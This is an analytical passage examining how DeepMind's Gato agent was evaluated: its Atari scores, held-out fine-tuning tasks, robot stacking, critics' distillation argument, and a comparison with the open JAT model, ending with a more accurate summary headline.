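Atari is the only domain in which Google DeepMind also compares Gato with people. Gato reached the average human score in 23 of 51 games and more than doubled it in 11. The paper's introduction lists outperforming humans at Atari among Gato's abilities, but Gato did so in fewer than half of the games. Its mean of 30.9% of the expert score looks much worse than reaching human level in 23 games, because many of the expert agents scored far above the human reference. A game can therefore count as a failure in the headline result even if Gato beat the average human score.

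### Trained tasks, with a demonstration

DeepMind ran 50 rollouts on each task, and Gato had trained on every task in the count. The 450 successes are therefore in-distribution results and give no direct evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

By default, each rollout began with the opening of a successful demonstration in Gato's context. Gato got no other label for the task, so it had to infer from the demonstration which of several similar tasks to do. It could rarely get much more information from the demonstration, because the context held 1,024 tokens and a single image could take more than a hundred. In some environments, that left room for only a few time steps.

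The choice of average matters more here than it did for LIBERO-Plus. Over the 542 tasks in domains with a published score, Gato's mean score is 76% if every task counts equally and 65% if every domain does. Without DM Lab, the task-weighted mean falls to 62%.

Google DeepMind also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, compared with Gato's 23. In the remaining seven, the agents that supplied the training data were also below the human average. The comparison suggests that learning all the tasks at once made Gato much worse at Atari, but it doesn't show why. Atari games made up less than a fifth of Gato's training sequences, so the specialist may have had more practice, or the other domains may have used up some of Gato's capacity. DeepMind's explanation is that Gato was too small, because its size had been limited so that it could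 control a real robot in real time.

### Four held-out tasks

The evidence on new tasks comes from a separate experiment. Google DeepMind removed all data for four tasks from pretraining, then fine-tuned models on 1 to 1,000 recorded episodes of each task. To save computing power, it used a version of Gato with 364 million weights, less than a third of the full model's size. It compared four starting points: pretraining on all the remaining data, pretraining only on data from the task's own domain, pretraining only on text and images, and no pretraining.

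| Held-out task | Result after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Swing up a pole on a cart (DM Control Suite) | All data did best, then own domain. Text and images gave no benefit over training from scratch. |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | The same order, with a smaller but consistent lead for all data. Text and images made the model worse than training from scratch. |
| Collect apples in the right order (DM Lab) | Own domain alone came close to the maximum reward of 19, and other data added nothing visible. Text and images alone also helped. |
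| Boxing (Atari) | No pretraining helped. Training from scratch seemed to work best. |

Pretraining improved on training from scratch in three of the four tasks, which is evidence of transfer, mostly from tasks in the same domain. For the apples task, DeepMind suggests that the text-and-image model benefited because DM Lab's images look fairly natural. For boxing, it suspects that the game looks too different from everything else in the data. This is a little surprising because the data included 51 other Atari games, but transfer between Atari games had proved difficult before.

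The pole and the assembly task are the most interesting, because the full mixture beat data from the task's own domain. The gain could come from distant domains such as games, or from more similar tasks. DeepMind doesn't specify whether "same domain" for the pole included the camera and altered-body versions of the Control Suite. If it didn't, the full mixture had extra data on very similar tasks.

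None of the four results is zero-shot. DeepMind would have preferred to show Gato a demonstration of the new task without changing its weights, but the context was too short. In early trials on new environments, Gato did not perform significantly better with a demonstration in the prompt than with no prompt.

The scoring was also generous. DeepMind tested each model every 100 steps of fine-tuning and reported the highest moving average, so it picked the best checkpoint on the test task itself. All four starting points had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the individual scores.

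Four tasks are too few to support a broad conclusion, particularly as all four came from domains Gato was trained on. Even if DeepMind had drawn them at random, three successes out of four would show only that pretraining helps on more than about 25% of such tasks, at one-sided 95% confidence.

### Stacking new blocks

The robot experiments used the full-sized Gato. In the first, a real arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The training data contained this task, but not the block shapes in five test sets. Google DeepMind ran 200 attempts per set without fine-tuning. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of them, compared with 49% for a published baseline trained only to stack.

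This is a zero-shot result for new shapes but not for a new task, because the goal stayed the same. Gato's overall lead of 1.2 points could easily be due to chance, and it depends on one set, in which Gato led by 11 points. On the other four sets combined, it was slightly behind. Training on hundreds of other tasks, including Atari games, therefore brought no clear benefit for stacking. It did no clear harm either, which is a respectable result for a network trained so broadly.

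In the second experiment, the robot had a new goal of stacking the blue block on the green one. Every stacking example in pretraining had red on blue. A person steered the arm through 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes, and DeepMind fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations of the same task. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts. A baseline trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded in 0.5% (one of 200). The baseline often moved towards the blue block but almost never completed a stable stack.

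A difference of nearly 60 points is far too large to be luck, and it is the best evidence in the paper that Gato's pretraining was useful. It only roughly measures the gain from transfer, because DeepMind doesn't say whether the baseline used the same network or whether it also had the simulated demonstrations. The difference also doesn't show which part of the pretraining helped. Gato had trained on about 400,000 successful episodes of stacking red on blue, and a model pretrained on those alone might have done just as well.

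A further experiment in simulation suggests the same. Google DeepMind took 364-million-weight models with different pretraining and adapted them to new block shapes. The model pretrained only on stacking did best. Even the one pretrained only on the Control Suite beat the model pretrained on the full mixture, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. DeepMind concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text to adapt to robot tasks.

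### Many policies in one network

Critics read these results as distillation, training one network to reproduce the behaviour of others. Oliver Sourbut, playing devil's advocate in his May 2022 post *Gato's Generalisation*, argued that Gato was no more general than the collection of experts it had learned from. He suspected that the network mostly identified the domain from the input's format, then used behaviour it had learned more or less separately for that domain.

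A folder containing all the expert agents, with a small program that picks the right one for each task, would by construction score close to 100% on most of the list, but it would have no agent for any other task. The 450 successes can't distinguish Gato from such a folder. DeepMind itself described a smaller model, trained on Meta-World's 50 tasks, as a single agent into which the experts' experience was "distilled".

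The held-out tasks could distinguish the two, and Sourbut drew a different lesson from them than DeepMind did. On his reading, fine-tuning was fast when pretraining had included closely related tasks, slow when it hadn't, and slower still when unrelated tasks interfered, as in boxing. He asked for more held-out tasks, including some from outside the trained domains, and for a comparison of Gato's size and computing requirements with those of its experts. Replacing hundreds of networks with a single smaller one would be a useful result in itself, but DeepMind didn't report that comparison.

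The main reply is that the critics were testing Gato against a claim its developers hadn't made. Google DeepMind set out to test whether one agent could become capable at many tasks, and whether it could then learn further ones "with little extra data". Distillation is a way to make one agent capable at many tasks, so it doesn't count against the first hypothesis. The relevant results for the second are the three held-out tasks on which pretraining helped and the blue-on-green stacking. A collection of separate experts has no single starting point for a new task, although someone could fine-tune whichever expert seemed closest. That would have been a demanding comparison, but DeepMind didn't include it for the four held-out tasks.

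Some defenders went further. In a discussion of *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one argued that the old problems of transfer and multi-task learning had "already largely vanished" even at this small scale. That is hard to reconcile with the boxing result, or with the stacking model that did better without the other domains. The critics were right about the headline result, which measures imitation. Their description of Gato as a store of separate policies fits the adaptation results less well, since such a network would have had no obvious advantage on a new task. But nearly all of the advantage DeepMind demonstrated came from related tasks. It tested adaptation from limited data much more thoroughly a year later with RoboCat.

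### What an open version added

Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built a similar model, JAT, in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, and released its weights, code, training data and expert agents. JAT is about a sixth of Gato's size. Its 157 control tasks involve playing Atari games, following BabyAI instructions, and controlling simulated robots and walking bodies. It was also trained on text and images.

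On Atari, JAT averaged 31.1% of the expert score, about the same as Gato's 30.9%. It scored lower than Gato on BabyAI (86.2% against 93.2%) and Meta-World (62.8% against 87.0%). Gallouédec and colleagues warn that such comparisons need "great caution", because the two models learned from different experts, so 100% represents a different level of performance for each.

The release is more useful for checking the measure than for ranking the models. The scores for every task are public, so a reader can apply Gato's threshold to JAT.

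| Domain | Tasks | JAT at 50% of expert score or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | 57 | 12 |
| BabyAI | 39 | 37 |
| Meta-World | 50 | 30 |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies and arms) | 11 | 8 |
| All | 157 | 87 (55%) |

The total depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If JAT had also trained on 254 DM Lab levels and passed the threshold on all of them, its share would have risen to 83% without any improvement on the other tasks.

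The raw scores also show that an "expert" agent can play poorly. JAT's experts fell below the human reference in 14 of the 57 Atari games. In Pitfall, random play earns −229 points, the expert averaged −1.4 and JAT averaged −6.7. Measured from random play, JAT reached 98% of the expert score, but the expert reached less than a tenth of the human score. In Bowling, the expert did slightly worse than random play, so JAT's score can't be expressed as a percentage of the expert's. Gato's experts were different agents, so these cases don't show that its scores have the same flaw, but Gato's paper has no comparable table that would let readers check.

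JAT receives the reward at each step instead of a demonstration in the prompt. In a test on ten Meta-World tasks, even a version without the reward reached an interquartile mean of 97.6% of the expert score. A policy can apparently often identify a task it was trained on from the starting situation, so Gato's prompts may have helped it less than they seem to. On the full set of tasks, however, JAT failed some Meta-World tasks completely, possibly because it couldn't tell which one it was supposed to do.

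Gallouédec and colleagues tested JAT only on tasks it had trained on, so their results add no evidence about held-out tasks. They also wrote that they knew of no work demonstrating transfer across domains in generalist agents. Given Gato's results on the pole and assembly tasks, that judgement is stricter than it needs to be, but it shows that those two results had done little to settle the question by 2024.

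### A headline the data support

An accurate headline has to keep trained and held-out tasks apart, name the reference and mention the fine-tuning. It could read as follows:

Gato learned to imitate other agents on 596 control tasks, many of them variants of each other. Usually prompted with a demonstration, it reached at least half of those agents' best sustained scores on more than 450 of the tasks. After fine-tuning, a smaller version did better than a network without pretraining on three of four held-out tasks from domains seen in training. The full network learned a new block-stacking goal after fine-tuning on 500 real demonstrations and some simulated ones.
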